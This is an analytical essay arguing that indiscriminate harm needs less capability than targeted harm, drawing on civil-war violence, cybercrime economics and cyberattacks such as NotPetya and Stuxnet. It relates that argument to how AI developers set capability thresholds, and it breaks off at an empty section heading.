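# Why indiscriminate harm needs less capability than targeted harm, and what that means for AI capability thresholds

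## What the claim says and what it leaves out

People who study terrorism, cybercrime and AI risk often claim that it takes less ability to harm whoever is within reach than to harm a particular person. An attacker with a chosen victim has to find that victim, get past whatever protects them, and avoid hurting so many others that the attack defeats its own purpose. An attacker who does not care who is hurt can skip much of that work. The claim matters for AI policy because the large AI companies have promised stronger safeguards once their models are capable enough to help with severe harm, and the level that counts as capable enough depends partly on which kind of attacker the companies have in mind.

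Brian Fishman makes a recent version of the claim in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (2026). He once led Facebook's work against terrorist groups and co-founded Cinder, which sells safety tools to AI companies, an interest he discloses. He argues that terrorists have "lower targeting standards" than armies, so they may find cheap weapons and weaker, freely downloadable AI models good enough where an army would not. This is plausible, but it combines a claim that is true by definition with several guesses about the world.

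### Discriminating and indiscriminate harm

In this report, harm is discriminating if the attacker succeeds only by hitting chosen targets and largely sparing everyone else, and indiscriminate if the attacker succeeds whoever is hit. Both definitions depend on what the attacker would count as success, regardless of who is actually hurt. A sniper who misses a general and kills a passer-by has attempted discriminating harm and failed.

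Selectivity, meaning how narrowly an attacker must confine an attack to chosen targets for it to succeed, comes in degrees. One killer may want a specific person dead, while another would kill anyone. Others fall in between and would accept any soldier, any customer of a certain bank, or any member of a certain religion. They have to do less to separate targets from other people than the first killer, but more than the second.

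The law of war uses the word "indiscriminate" differently. Article 51(4) of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, bans three kinds of attack under that name:

- attacks that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective;
- attacks with a weapon or method that nobody can direct at a specific military objective;
- attacks with a weapon or method whose effects nobody can limit as the Protocol requires.

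Attacks of all three kinds by their nature hit military targets and civilians "without distinction". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets these rules, explained the list in a paper on explosive weapons. It says the first item depends on how the attacker uses a weapon and could apply to any weapon (ICRC, 2014). The second covers weapons that strike blindly and those too inaccurate for the circumstances. For the third, the ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks* points to weapons with effects "uncontrollable in time and space". Its example, taken from a US Air Force pamphlet, is biological weapons, which an attacker may aim at a military target but cannot control after launch. France voted against the article at the diplomatic conference because it thought the paragraph too complex for an army defending its own country. The ICRC nonetheless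 treats the definition as customary law, in civil wars as well as wars between states.

The definitions used here depend on what the attacker wanted, while Article 51(4) of the Protocol depends on where the attacker aimed the weapon and how far its effects could spread, so the same attack can be classified differently. An officer who releases a pathogen at enemy barracks, hoping to infect only soldiers, makes an indiscriminate attack in law, but he intends discriminating harm and has chosen a weapon that cannot deliver it. A gunman who fires into a market because any victim will do is a clear case of indiscriminate harm as defined here, but the Protocol bans attacks on civilians as such separately, in Article 51(2). The Protocol also covers only armed conflict, which excludes most of the criminals and lone attackers who worry AI companies.

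### What follows from logic alone

Suppose two attackers want to do the same amount of damage, such as ruining one company. The first needs to ruin a particular company without harming its neighbours, while the second will accept any company. Every attack that would satisfy the first attacker would also satisfy the second, but an attack that ruins a different company would satisfy only the second.

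Let D be the set of outcomes that the careful attacker counts as success, and I the set that the careless attacker counts as success. Every outcome in D is also in I, so any plan is at least as likely to produce an outcome in I as one in D. Suppose c is the least capability at which some plan gives the careful attacker a given chance of success, such as 50%. With the same capability, the careless attacker can use the same plan and have at least the same chance, so he never needs more than c. He may need less if an easier plan would also work for him.

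The claim that indiscriminate harm never needs more capability than targeted harm follows from the definitions, but it is rather weak because it allows both to need exactly the same amount. The stronger claim, that indiscriminate harm needs *far* less capability, depends on how much of an attacker's work goes into finding and reaching particular targets and sparing everyone else, which can't be determined from definitions alone. Kalyvas (2004) argues in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* that indiscriminate violence is "much cheaper" than selective violence, but his evidence comes from civil wars, and a computer network or a disease may behave quite differently.

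The argument also holds only if both attackers seek the same amount of harm. If the targeted attacker wants one victim and the indiscriminate attacker wants a thousand, D is no longer a subset of I.

### A worked example

Suppose there are 500 possible targets, and an attack has a 1% chance of bringing down each one, independently of the others.

If an attack has an independent 1% chance of killing each of 500 people, the chance that all 500 survive is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 0.7%. An attacker who will settle for any of them therefore succeeds 99.3% of the time, while one who needs a particular target succeeds 1% of the time. If the second attacker must also avoid hurting 50 bystanders, each with an independent 2% risk of injury, the chance that all of them escape is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36%. With the same equipment and skill, the chance of success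 then falls to 36% of 1%, which is 0.36%, or roughly one in 275.

Sparing bystanders is a separate ability from hitting the target. In the example, an attacker who always hit the named target would still succeed only 36% of the time, and better aim would help him only if it also lowered the risk to bystanders.

The same calculation can show how capable an attacker has to be. To have an even chance of bringing down at least one target, an attacker needs about a 0.14% chance against each. An even chance against a named target requires a 50% chance against that one, which is about 360 times as high. The real gap may be wider, because people single out targets that are often better protected than average. If the named target falls with probability 0.1% instead of 1%, the odds drop tenfold for an attacker who wants that target but barely change for one who will accept any target.

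But the example favours the claim, because the careless attacker gets 500 draws and the careful one gets only one. If the careful attacker could try his one target 500 times, with fresh odds each time, he would also bring it down 99.3% of the time. If every try also took the same effort, the careless attacker would have no advantage in hitting a target. He has an advantage only if reaching many targets takes little more effort than reaching one, and if a defence that has held once is likely to hold again. Both conditions are often true of computer attacks, but either may fail elsewhere.

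Whether the defences fail independently matters just as much. The table below adds a case in which all 500 targets share one defence, which fails 1% of the time and exposes every target when it does. It also adds an attacker who needs 100 victims and does not care which.

| What the attacker needs | 500 separate defences | One shared defence |
|---|---|---|
| Any one target | 99.3% | 1% |
| The named target | 1% | 1% |
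| The named target, with all 50 bystanders spared | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Any 100 targets | practically zero | 1% |

If all the targets share one defence, an attacker who will accept any target has no advantage over one who needs a particular target, because breaking that defence exposes them all. The advantage is partly restored if the 500 targets are split into ten groups of fifty, each with its own defence. An attacker who will accept any target then succeeds 9.6% of the time. The advantage therefore depends on the number of separate defences, which may be much smaller than the number of targets.

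In the bottom row, where targets have separate defences, the attacker who needs 100 victims can expect about five, and his chance of reaching 100 is less than one in 10^90. He doesn't care who the victims are, yet he is much less likely to succeed than the attacker who needs one named victim. To get an even chance, he would have to raise his success rate against each target from 1% to about 20%. Needing many victims can therefore add more difficulty than not caring who they are removes. Which aim is harder also depends on the attacker's ability, because harming any 100 targets becomes easier than harming the named one once his success rate per target exceeds about 18%.

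A shared defence also removes the indiscriminate attacker's advantage when he wants one victim, but it raises his chance of harming a hundred from almost zero to 1%.

### Scale and selectivity

Scale is how much harm an attack does, whoever suffers it. It is independent of selectivity, since an attack can be both discriminating and catastrophic, or neither. Writers often confuse the two. Fishman, for instance, expects AI to matter to terrorists mainly because it can "deliver destruction discriminately, rather than at a catastrophic scale". His worry about targeted attacks is reasonable, but he contrasts selectivity with scale as if they were opposites. Scholars of political violence have met a similar problem, and Francisco Gutiérrez-Sanín and Elisabeth Jean Wood, in *What Should We Mean by “Pattern of Political Violence”?* (2017), treat targeting and frequency as separate dimensions of what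 an armed group does.

A payroll clerk in a firm of 10,000 people could do four kinds of harm. If he docks the pay of the one manager he hates, the harm is small and discriminating. If he corrupts a single line of the pay file without checking whose it is, the harm is small and indiscriminate. If he underpays every member of one trade union and pays everyone else correctly, the harm is large and discriminating, and he will need a membership list that the payroll system may not hold. If he deletes the whole pay run, the harm is large and indiscriminate.

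The logical argument applies to the clerk's options only when they harm the same number of people. Leaving several thousand people unpaid, whoever they are, cannot be harder than leaving the same number of union members unpaid and nobody else. The argument doesn't show whether deleting the whole pay run is easier than docking the manager's pay. In this firm the deletion might well be easier, because one file covers everybody. But if the firm still paid its staff from 10,000 separate envelopes, stealing them all would take far longer than stealing the manager's.

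People make this diagonal comparison whenever they compare a pandemic with an assassination, or a worldwide computer outage with a break-in at one ministry. In each pair, the bigger harm is also less selective. Whether it needs more or less capability depends on the case.

A low capability requirement also does not mean that attacks will follow, and the claim does not cover how many people would want to carry them out. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that knowing how to build a weapon has rarely been the only obstacle. Materials, organisation and willingness can be obstacles too. For example, a terrorist group that relies on a local population for recruits, resources and legitimacy risks losing all three if it kills indiscriminately.

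### Thresholds, evaluations and uplift

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Most of the leading companies have written such levels into public safety policies. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with public safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of them used capability thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes these thresholds as part of "if-then commitments". If a model reaches the threshold, the developer tightens its security, restricts or monitors what users can do, or takes some other step it decided on in advance.

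To choose the level, developers start from a threat model, an account of how somebody could use an AI model to cause severe harm, and work back to the abilities the model would need. Google DeepMind, in a passage that METR quotes, defines its levels as the "minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to enable such harm. That minimum depends on which attackers the developer considers. If an indiscriminate attacker can do equally severe harm with less help, the minimum should be based on him, and a developer who pictured a more careful attacker will have put the threshold too high. Even a well-placed threshold measures danger only indirectly, since capabilities are "an indirect proxy for risk", according to the *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, a body that AI companies set up.

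A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, and developers compare its results with the threshold. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes each harmful outcome as a gate at some height. Each attacker arrives with part of a ladder, built out of money, skill, materials and helpers, and an AI model may add rungs. Musheno says that the height of the gate measures only how hard the outcome is for that attacker to reach, not how bad it would be. In these terms, an attacker who stops caring who gets hurt faces a gate that is no higher than before and may be much lower.

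A model's uplift is how much more a person can do with it than with the tools already available. Researchers usually measure uplift with a controlled trial, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it without. The result depends on who takes part. Trials with beginners test the floor, which is what the least able users can do with a model, while work with specialists comes closer to the ceiling, the most that the model can do in expert hands. Fishman thinks that "raising the capability floor is as revolutionary as blowing away the ceiling". If indiscriminate harm does need less capability, that would probably show first at the floor.

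Sources define "uplift" differently, however. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several of these definitions. In a paper from the research organisation RAND, the word covers any improvement in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI safety institute uses it for what bad actors could do in the real world. OpenAI, which rarely used the term, meant the improvement of one model version over another. Companies have still written the word into their thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one developer whose threshold for weapons of mass destruction depends on "material uplift" but gives no figure for how much uplift is material.

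## What choosing a target costs: evidence from civil wars and internet crime

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas asked why armies in civil wars so often massacre people whose cooperation they need. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Cormac Herley (2010) asked why most internet users escape harm even though they neglect basic security. Both concluded that singling people out takes a lot of resources. But the attackers they studied want obedience or money, and some of their conclusions depend on those goals.

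### Knowing whom to punish

In most civil wars, rebels live among civilians, who can feed them, hide them or report them. Both sides use violence to stop civilians from helping the enemy. Kalyvas calls this violence selective if it punishes people for what they did as individuals, and indiscriminate if it targets them for belonging to a group, whatever they did. The group is usually everyone in a certain place. Indiscriminate violence in this sense still has a target, so Kalyvas is comparing more selective violence with less selective violence, not with violence that has no target.

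An officer can shell a village knowing only its location, but to punish the one household there that feeds the rebels, he has to know which household it is, and often only the neighbours can tell him. Kalyvas (2006) argues in *The Logic of Violence* that the most common source of such knowledge, and probably the most effective, is denunciation, in which civilians volunteer names. The other sources he discusses include captured documents, paid informers and torture.

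Denouncing a neighbour is dangerous, because the victim's family can denounce the informant to the other side. People will usually talk only to a side that controls the area well enough to protect them. A British officer in Malaya said his side couldn't get information without the population's support, couldn't win that support until it had freed people from terrorism, and couldn't free them without killing the terrorists, which required information.

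From this, Kalyvas predicts that selective violence should be most common where one side is dominant but not in full control. It should be rarer under full control, because few people there dare to help the enemy, and where neither side has the upper hand, because nobody dares to denounce anyone. Indiscriminate violence should be most common where the attacker has least control. *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas, 2012) reports a test that used US military data on hamlets in Vietnam. The communist Vietcong used selective violence much more often in hamlets they mostly controlled than in those they fully controlled or were still fighting over. Their opponents bombed and shelled hamlets most heavily where the Vietcong had full control.

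Differences in brutality between armies wouldn't alone explain indiscriminate violence, because the same group's behaviour changes depending on whether it has informants to name targets. Observers associate indiscriminate violence with governments more than with rebels, which Kalyvas attributes to rebels usually having organised the villages first. Rebels also use it when they lack informants, which happens in cities, in villages that have set up pro-government militias, and after they lose their local organisation, as in Algeria in 1997.

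### What was cheap about it

Kalyvas concludes that armies turn to indiscriminate violence mainly because it takes fewer resources. Finding and removing enemies one at a time requires a large organisation, which most governments find they can't afford. When the German high command wanted order in the occupied Soviet Union, it told commanders to apply "suitable draconian measures" instead of asking for more troops. Kalyvas also cites estimates that killing a single rebel cost £10,000 in Kenya, more than $200,000 in Malaya and $373,000 in Vietnam. He gives no matching figures for indiscriminate killing, so these estimates don't show how much an army saved by switching to it.

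Indiscriminate shelling may not have saved any money. An American adviser in one Vietnamese province said that his side had fired $500,000 worth of howitzer shells in a month at targets nobody had observed. The province's entire intelligence budget was $300. Kalyvas treats this as an institutional failure. American advisers went home after six months or a year, just as they began to understand the war, and South Vietnamese officers could look aggressive by shelling without risking a defeat.

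But the adviser's figures also show that his side had plenty of shells and few names of people to target. The Vietcong had informants in the villages, and by one estimate they selectively assassinated as many as 50,000 people in 15 years. Indiscriminate violence therefore mainly reduced the need for local knowledge. This makes it awkward to rank attackers by capability, because the side with far less money and technology was more selective.

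An attacker with enough power can sometimes learn whom to target without controlling the area. In the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, paramilitaries used selective violence even in neighbourhoods that rebels nearly controlled. Gonzalo Vargas, whose study Kalyvas reviews, found that the paramilitaries got their intelligence mainly from guerrilla defectors. Other researchers found that Israel, which was far stronger than its opponents, used selective violence in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled.

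Many of the names are wrong, however. Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher's *How “Free” is Free Riding in Civil Wars?* (2007) examines the Phoenix Program, an American-backed effort to kill, jail or win over Vietcong agents one by one, and assumes that its lists included many innocent people. It also cites military intelligence officers who told the ICRC that coalition forces in Iraq had arrested 70% to 90% of their detainees by mistake. Kalyvas thinks that an army can make some errors and still deter people from helping the enemy, as long as they believe that its targeting is accurate. That belief doesn't help an attacker who has to hit the right person.

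### Why it backfires, and when it doesn't

Armies that punish whole villages hope that the innocent will restrain the guilty or report them. Kalyvas argues that this usually fails, because people have little reason to stay out of trouble if doing so doesn't keep them safe. In occupied Greece, German reprisals hit pro-German families as hard as anyone else. The innocent may even fare worse than the guilty, because rebels expect an attack and hide, while people who think they have nothing to fear stay at home. About 70% of the inhabitants of El Mozote, in El Salvador, had left before the army massacred the village in 1981, and those who remained were the least politically committed.

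When staying neutral is as dangerous as fighting, joining rebels who can offer protection becomes the safer choice. Survivors also want revenge. A 13-year-old rebel in Darfur told a reporter, "They killed my father, so I joined". Villagers often have less influence over rebels than the army assumes. In April 1944, when the people of Malandreni, in southern Greece, wanted communist partisans to cancel an ambush that would bring German reprisals, the partisans' regional leader asked the villagers' messenger whether he represented the Germans.

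Most of this requires a rival that can protect people. Kalyvas sets out the combinations as follows:

| | Rebels can protect civilians | Rebels can't protect civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Government violence is selective | Outcome unclear | Civilians support the government |
| Government violence is indiscriminate | Civilians support the rebels | Civilians support the government |

Massacres can suppress resistance when the rebels are too weak to protect anyone. In October 1941 German troops burned two villages in northern Greece and shot all 207 male inhabitants, in reprisal for killings by a small partisan group. Men from the surrounding villages then formed militias to keep the partisans out and handed a few of them over, and resistance faded that winter. By 1943–44 the Greek partisans were strong enough to shelter civilians and punish collaborators, and similar reprisals failed. So of the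 two conditions Kalyvas gives for indiscriminate violence, scarce information explains why an army is tempted to use it, while a steep imbalance of power explains why it can succeed.

Kalyvas calls it a conjecture that indiscriminate violence generally backfires. Nobody knows how many people would have joined the rebels without the massacres, and later studies of particular wars have produced conflicting results.

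He also finds that most armies and rebel groups become more selective as a war goes on. After German forces killed more than 1,300 Greek villagers in December 1943, their commanders were ordered to seize the actual culprits and to use reprisals only as a second option. Officers never fully complied, but in the spring and summer of 1944 a fast-growing force of Greek auxiliaries brought the local knowledge that German troops lacked. In Vietnam, the United States moved from indiscriminate violence to the more selective Phoenix Program, and violence in Barrancabermeja also grew more selective over time. The shift was often partial. In the Argolid, the Greek region Kalyvas studied most closely, selective violence accounted for 49.86% of civilian deaths and indiscriminate violence for the rest.

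Armies may have switched to targeted violence because massacres backfired, or because they had found people who would give them names. In Greece both happened within a few months of each other, so we can't use that case to tell the two explanations apart.

### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

Internet criminals rarely need informants, but they too have to decide how much effort a victim is worth. Herley imagines two of them. Carl uses scalable attacks such as spam, which cost little more to send to two million people than to one million. Klara attacks people individually, so twice as many victims take her twice as much work. For either of them, let N be the number of people attacked, Y the yield (the share of attacks that succeed), V the average value extracted from each victim, and C(N) the cost. Profit is then

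P(N) = N × Y × V − C(N)

For Carl, C(2N) is far less than 2C(N), while for Klara C(2N) = 2C(N). With the same budget, Carl therefore reaches many more people. Using the subscript s for his scalable attack and n for her non-scalable one, Klara earns at least as much as Carl only if

Yₙ/Yₛ ≥ (Nₛ/Nₙ) × (Vₛ/Vₙ)

If Carl reaches 10,000 times as many people as Klara, and each of her victims is worth 1,000 times as much as one of his, she has to succeed with ten times as large a share of the people she attacks to earn as much as he does.

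The gap in reach can be much wider than that. One documented campaign sent 350 million spam emails and earned $2,800. If it cost as much as it earned, Klara could attack only 386 people for the same money, assuming each attack took an hour of minimum-wage work. Personalising Carl's emails wouldn't be profitable either. Herley cites an experiment with phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving up passwords or other details, in which personalisation raised the success rate from 16% to 72%. But each email in the spam campaign earned less than a thousandth of a cent, so even that improvement would justify spending less than $0.00003 more per email. These calculations predate AI models that can write convincing personal messages, and cheaper tailoring would change the results.

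Herley therefore thinks Klara can't compete on yield alone, though his own figures are less one-sided. He quotes a pharmacy spam yield of 8 per 100 million emails. At that rate, 350 million emails would produce 28 buyers, and Klara could match Carl by succeeding with 28 of her 386 targets, or about 7%. Herley concedes that yields this low leave her some hope. But he expects her position to get worse because automated crime floods the market with stolen goods and lowers their price, while her costs per victim stay the same.

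Klara's better option is to pick people who are worth more than average. This works only if value is concentrated in a few people and she can see who they are. Otherwise, she can "do no better than attack indiscriminately". Wealth and fame are very concentrated. Herley says that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. That looks too low, but his argument holds as long as most people fall below the average. Klara should then ignore nearly everyone, which helps explain why so many careless users never come to harm.

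Scalable attacks still aren't easy. Herley points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that most types of attack don't scale, and that even automated ones require someone to set up infrastructure. He also compares profits rather than the minimum an attacker needs to do any harm. Someone who wants a single victim, and doesn't care who, might spend less by working on one person for an hour than by running a campaign.

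### Good victims are hard to find

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) treats a criminal's choice of target as a classification problem, much like screening patients for a rare disease. Some people are "viable", meaning that attacking them would pay, and attacking anyone else wastes effort. The attacker can't see who is viable, but he can score each person on whatever he can observe.

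Let d be the share of people who are viable, G the net gain from attacking one of them, and C the cost of attacking someone who isn't viable. Suppose the attacker goes after a share tp of the viable people (the true positives) and a share fp of everyone else (the false positives). In a population of N people, his expected return is

E(R) = (d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C) × N

Attacking everybody sets both tp and fp to 1, and is profitable only if d is greater than C/(G + C). Otherwise the attacker has to select targets. Lowering the score at which he attacks catches more viable people but also wastes more attacks, so he should stop lowering it when the extra losses would cancel the extra gains.

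Herley works through a case in which the gain is nine times the cost and a viable person scores higher than a non-viable one 90% of the time. The table applies his rates to a million people.

| | 1 in 10 people viable | 1 in 100 people viable |
|---|---|---|
| Viable people | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Viable people the attacker should pursue | 81,800 | 3,400 |
| Wasted attacks | about 164,000 | about 13,000 |
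| Profit, as a multiple of the cost of one wasted attack | about 572,000 | about 18,000 |

When viable people become ten times rarer, the number of people the attacker can profitably pursue falls 24-fold and his profit falls about 32-fold, even though the attack works as well as before and each success is worth as much. He risks wasting effort on so many more people for each viable one that it is profitable to pursue only people with the highest scores, so he leaves about two-thirds of the viable people alone.

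Variety among the victims hurts the attacker in a similar way. If the viable people fall into 20 equal groups, each vulnerable to a different attack, the share worth pursuing drops from 34% to about 2%. The number of separate defences also mattered in the earlier example of 500 targets, but here the attacker loses even though the total number of vulnerable people stays the same.

Better scores would help, but they are hard to get. Herley calculates that if one person in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the attacker must find traits that are 500 times as common among viable people as among the rest. For comparison, he cites figures showing that a mammogram is about 14.5 times as likely to be positive for a woman with breast cancer as for a woman without it. Doctors have had decades of work and millions of cases to learn from, whereas a criminal learns mostly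 from his own successes, which are few when viable victims are rare.

Some scammers avoid the work of choosing targets by getting victims to select themselves. Herley's "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" explains how this works. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to a long correspondence. A ridiculous story about a fortune in Nigeria puts off people who would have seen through the scam later, and leaves the scammer with the most gullible.

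### If the attacker only wants damage

Kalyvas limits his theory to wars in which at least one side wants to control the population under attack, and he excludes campaigns to exterminate or expel people. Indiscriminate violence does little to undermine an attacker who wants only to cause damage. Massacres make civilians less willing to obey an army and drive them to its enemy, but a lone attacker who needs nobody's obedience loses little when survivors hate him. Kalyvas and Kocher similarly argue that in conventional wars, aerial bombing may demoralize civilians, but they can't switch sides. Armies become more selective over time, but I see no particular reason to expect the same of an attacker who wants only damage, unless he belongs to a group that depends on public support.

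The need for information does carry over, because an attacker has to find a hidden target whatever his motive. Skipping the search saves him more effort when targets are better hidden. In the wars that Kalyvas studied, rebels and their helpers looked like everyone else. He allows that denunciation may matter little in wars where people's visible identities show which side they belong to. A famous politician is even easier to find. An attacker may still have to get past the politician's bodyguards, but the evidence on denunciation can't show how hard that is.

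Herley's distinction between Carl and Klara also holds for destructive attackers, because whether an attack can be automated doesn't depend on the attacker's motive. If harm replaces value in his formula, a scalable attack still reaches far more people for the same money. Klara's method still makes sense when a few targets would suffer far more than the rest and she can identify them.

More targets become worth attacking when the attacker doesn't need to make money. A thief who steals a bank password still has to get the money out, and banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them. Herley notes that attackers with other motives often succeed as soon as they gain access. If dropping the need for money raised the share of viable targets from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 in the case above, and nothing else changed, the attacker could pursue 24 times as many of them. A glut of stolen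 passwords wouldn't affect this attacker either. Herley's reassurance that most people are safe because attacking them isn't profitable therefore doesn't extend to attackers who aren't trying to make money. Herley leaves open which targets those attackers would favour.

A destructive attacker with a limited budget still has to choose his targets. If he can make only 1,000 attempts, he wants the 1,000 that are most likely to succeed, and with bad luck he could still use up his budget without a success. Herley calculates that an attacker who succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of getting nothing from his first 1,000. But ranking targets matters less when more of them would satisfy him, and he can skip it if nearly all of them would.

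Both men probably understate how hard it is to harm one named victim and nobody else. Klara wants rich victims but no one in particular, so she can drop a difficult target and try the next, and she has no reason to protect anybody else from her attacks. Kalyvas's selective killers do want bystanders to feel safe, but he accounts for the difficulty of finding the right person, not the difficulty of sparing the people nearby. Sparing them may be easy for a gunman who knows where his victim lives, but it could be very hard for someone whose weapon spreads.

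## Cyberattacks: the price of control, and how AI is changing it

The criminals Herley describes don't care whose computers they reach. An attacker who does care must also keep the damage off everyone else's machines, which is difficult because a program can easily copy itself and most computers run similar software. Attackers have managed it, but only with time and detailed knowledge of the target. One of the most expensive cyberattacks on record probably spread as far as it did because its makers had too little of both.

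### Keeping an attack on its target

Cyberattacks can be confined to their targets, but they gained a reputation for being indiscriminate because the famous early ones were. Most of those were worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. In 2003 a worm called Blaster disrupted an American railway's signals and Air Canada's check-in system, though neither was its target. Several later attacks caused no significant damage beyond the intended victim. Junk traffic swamped Estonia's internet links in 2007 and Georgia's in 2008. Attackers, apparently Iranian, erased disks at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, and North Korea did much the same to Sony Pictures in 2014.

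To confine a cyberattack, the attacker must be able to direct it at a chosen system, and hitting that system must not do much harm to others. Directing the attack requires knowing enough to tell the target apart from every other computer, and designing the attack to do no harm elsewhere. Avoiding harm to others also requires knowing what depends on the target, which is often harder to find out. For example, if an attacker disables a foreign ministry's mail server and the health ministry uses the same server, the health ministry's mail stops too, and the attacker may learn this only afterwards.

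A partly broken computer can also do more harm to other systems than a destroyed one. Programmers usually plan for a lost connection, but they are less likely to plan for a machine that stays connected and sends late or wrong data. The systems that rely on it may keep using that data and make the damage worse. An attacker who wants to limit the damage therefore has to understand how other people's systems will react.

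Stuxnet, the program that broke centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, also reached computers in Indonesia, India and the United States. It did physical damage only at Natanz because its makers knew the plant's equipment in detail and wrote the program to act only there. They limited it this way because they wanted to keep breaking centrifuges for a long time, and damage anywhere else might have exposed the program.

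The attackers at Sony succeeded without that sort of engineering. They used standard methods, but they spent months exploring the company's network, and people chose which systems to attack. So a patient attacker with ordinary tools can sometimes be precise.

Perkovich and Levite (2017) write in *Understanding Cyber Conflict* that turning cyber capabilities into dependable weapons "presents formidable challenges", but they explicitly exclude criminal tools and terror weapons from this claim. Armed forces need to predict what an attack will do and avoid side effects, while a terrorist might accept not knowing what it will do.

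Some attacks, however, give a careless attacker little advantage. A flood of traffic has to be aimed at someone, so even an attacker who would accept any victim still has to aim it. He only avoids checking whether the flood will also hit others, such as small websites that share the victim's equipment.

### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), explains why control takes so much work. He compares a hacker to a spy who takes a job in a factory to sabotage it. Both work secretly through a system that somebody else designed and owns, and both usually fail if the owner notices too early. The hacker has to study the system, find a way in, stay hidden and then make the system do something its owner didn't intend.

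Maschmeyer argues that this forces attackers to make trade-offs between speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon an operation has an effect after it starts. Intensity covers how badly each target suffers and how many targets there are. Control is the attacker's command of the system and of the attack's effects. Working faster leaves less time for study, so mistakes become more likely. Reaching more systems raises the chance that a victim will notice. More control takes more preparation and usually means fewer targets. An attacker can maximise at most two of the three, and trying for both intensity and control makes an operation extremely slow. Stuxnet, for example, took about five years to develop.

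He tested the idea on five operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017. Investigators attribute four of them to Sandworm, a hacking group in Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. The GRU was probably also behind the fifth, in 2014.

| Operation | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Computers failed for up to 20 hours, but staff restored them before the vote |
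| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power for up to six hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv lost power for 75 minutes, and an attempt at lasting damage failed |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers stopped working in Ukraine, and the program reached 65 countries |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 victims, mostly with temporary disruption |

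NotPetya and BadRabbit are the most useful comparison because Sandworm built both from largely the same code. NotPetya spread automatically and permanently destroyed data. For BadRabbit, the group made the damage reversible and stopped the program from spreading automatically. Preparation took twice as long, and the number of victims fell from hundreds of thousands to a couple of hundred. Maschmeyer takes this as evidence that control reduces speed and intensity.

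The fall in scale is convincing evidence, but the difference in preparation time is weaker. Sandworm seems to have started on BadRabbit in September 2016, three months before it started on NotPetya, so the extra months can't all have gone into correcting NotPetya's mistakes. BadRabbit's targeting is also open to doubt, since 65% of its victims were in Russia, which Maschmeyer calls curious. A group that had worked to control its malware would presumably have spared its own country, unless, as forensic evidence suggests, the wider attack was a decoy for a narrower one on Ukrainian infrastructure.

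The other operations show that a quick attack on a particular target can fail. The attack on the election commission was narrow and took the least preparation of the five, but the hackers overlooked the commission's backups. The two attacks on the power grid took far longer, partly because the hackers had to learn how the equipment worked, and engineers still restored power within hours by switching to manual control. In these cases the attackers didn't have enough control to make the damage last, and an indiscriminate attacker would have had the same problem.

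Maschmeyer measures control by four things: whether the victim discovers the operation early, whether it fails to have its effect, how quickly the victim can undo that effect, and how much collateral damage it does. An attacker who will accept any victim can ignore collateral damage. The other three still matter, but they matter less for any single target if the attacker has thousands. An indiscriminate attacker therefore needs less control, and how much less depends on how many targets one attack can reach.

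NotPetya also hurt Russia, because the United States responded by imposing sanctions and charging six GRU officers. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Maschmeyer uses this example to distinguish an attack's impact from its strategic value, since NotPetya damaged Ukraine's economy but brought penalties that its makers hadn't planned for. An attacker with no state to protect and no policy to advance has less to lose from such penalties.

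### Healey's objection

Jason Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, accepts that the trade-offs exist but thinks Maschmeyer underrates attacks in which one operation reaches many victims. He points to SolarWinds, a Russian spying operation that gained access to 18,000 organisations through a single supplier. Worms can also reach many victims, because so many computers share the same weaknesses. Healey is not surprised that the most successful operations Maschmeyer studied were of this kind. He would also add secrecy as a fourth thing that attackers trade away, citing Chinese hackers who broke into more than 30,000 mail servers with little attempt to hide.

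Healey suggested that a desperate state might destroy the internet. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, asks what strategic goal this would serve "except for creating mayhem", and replies that a larger attack carries a greater risk of losing control and that reaching many victims doesn't make an attack useful.

That is a fair question for a government, but some attackers want mayhem, and Maschmeyer's reasons for doubting that large attacks are useful mostly don't apply to them. He and Healey disagree about how much cyberattacks help states reach political goals, but they agree that one operation can reach a very large number of victims and that attackers find an operation that large hard to control.

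The mail-server case also shows why a careful attacker might start attacking more widely. According to Maschmeyer, the hackers first spied on a few targets, then went after a much broader group once a security company had detected them and published details. Limiting their targets had helped them stay hidden, so they had less reason to hold back after they were exposed.

The SolarWinds attack, by contrast, began broadly and then narrowed. Russian spies could enter 18,000 organisations, but they exploited only a little over a hundred. A selective attacker can break into many organisations first and choose among them later, provided each additional break-in takes almost no effort. Targeting this way takes less work than the usual picture of a patient break-in suggests, but the spies still had to decide which organisations to exploit.

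### Four events compared

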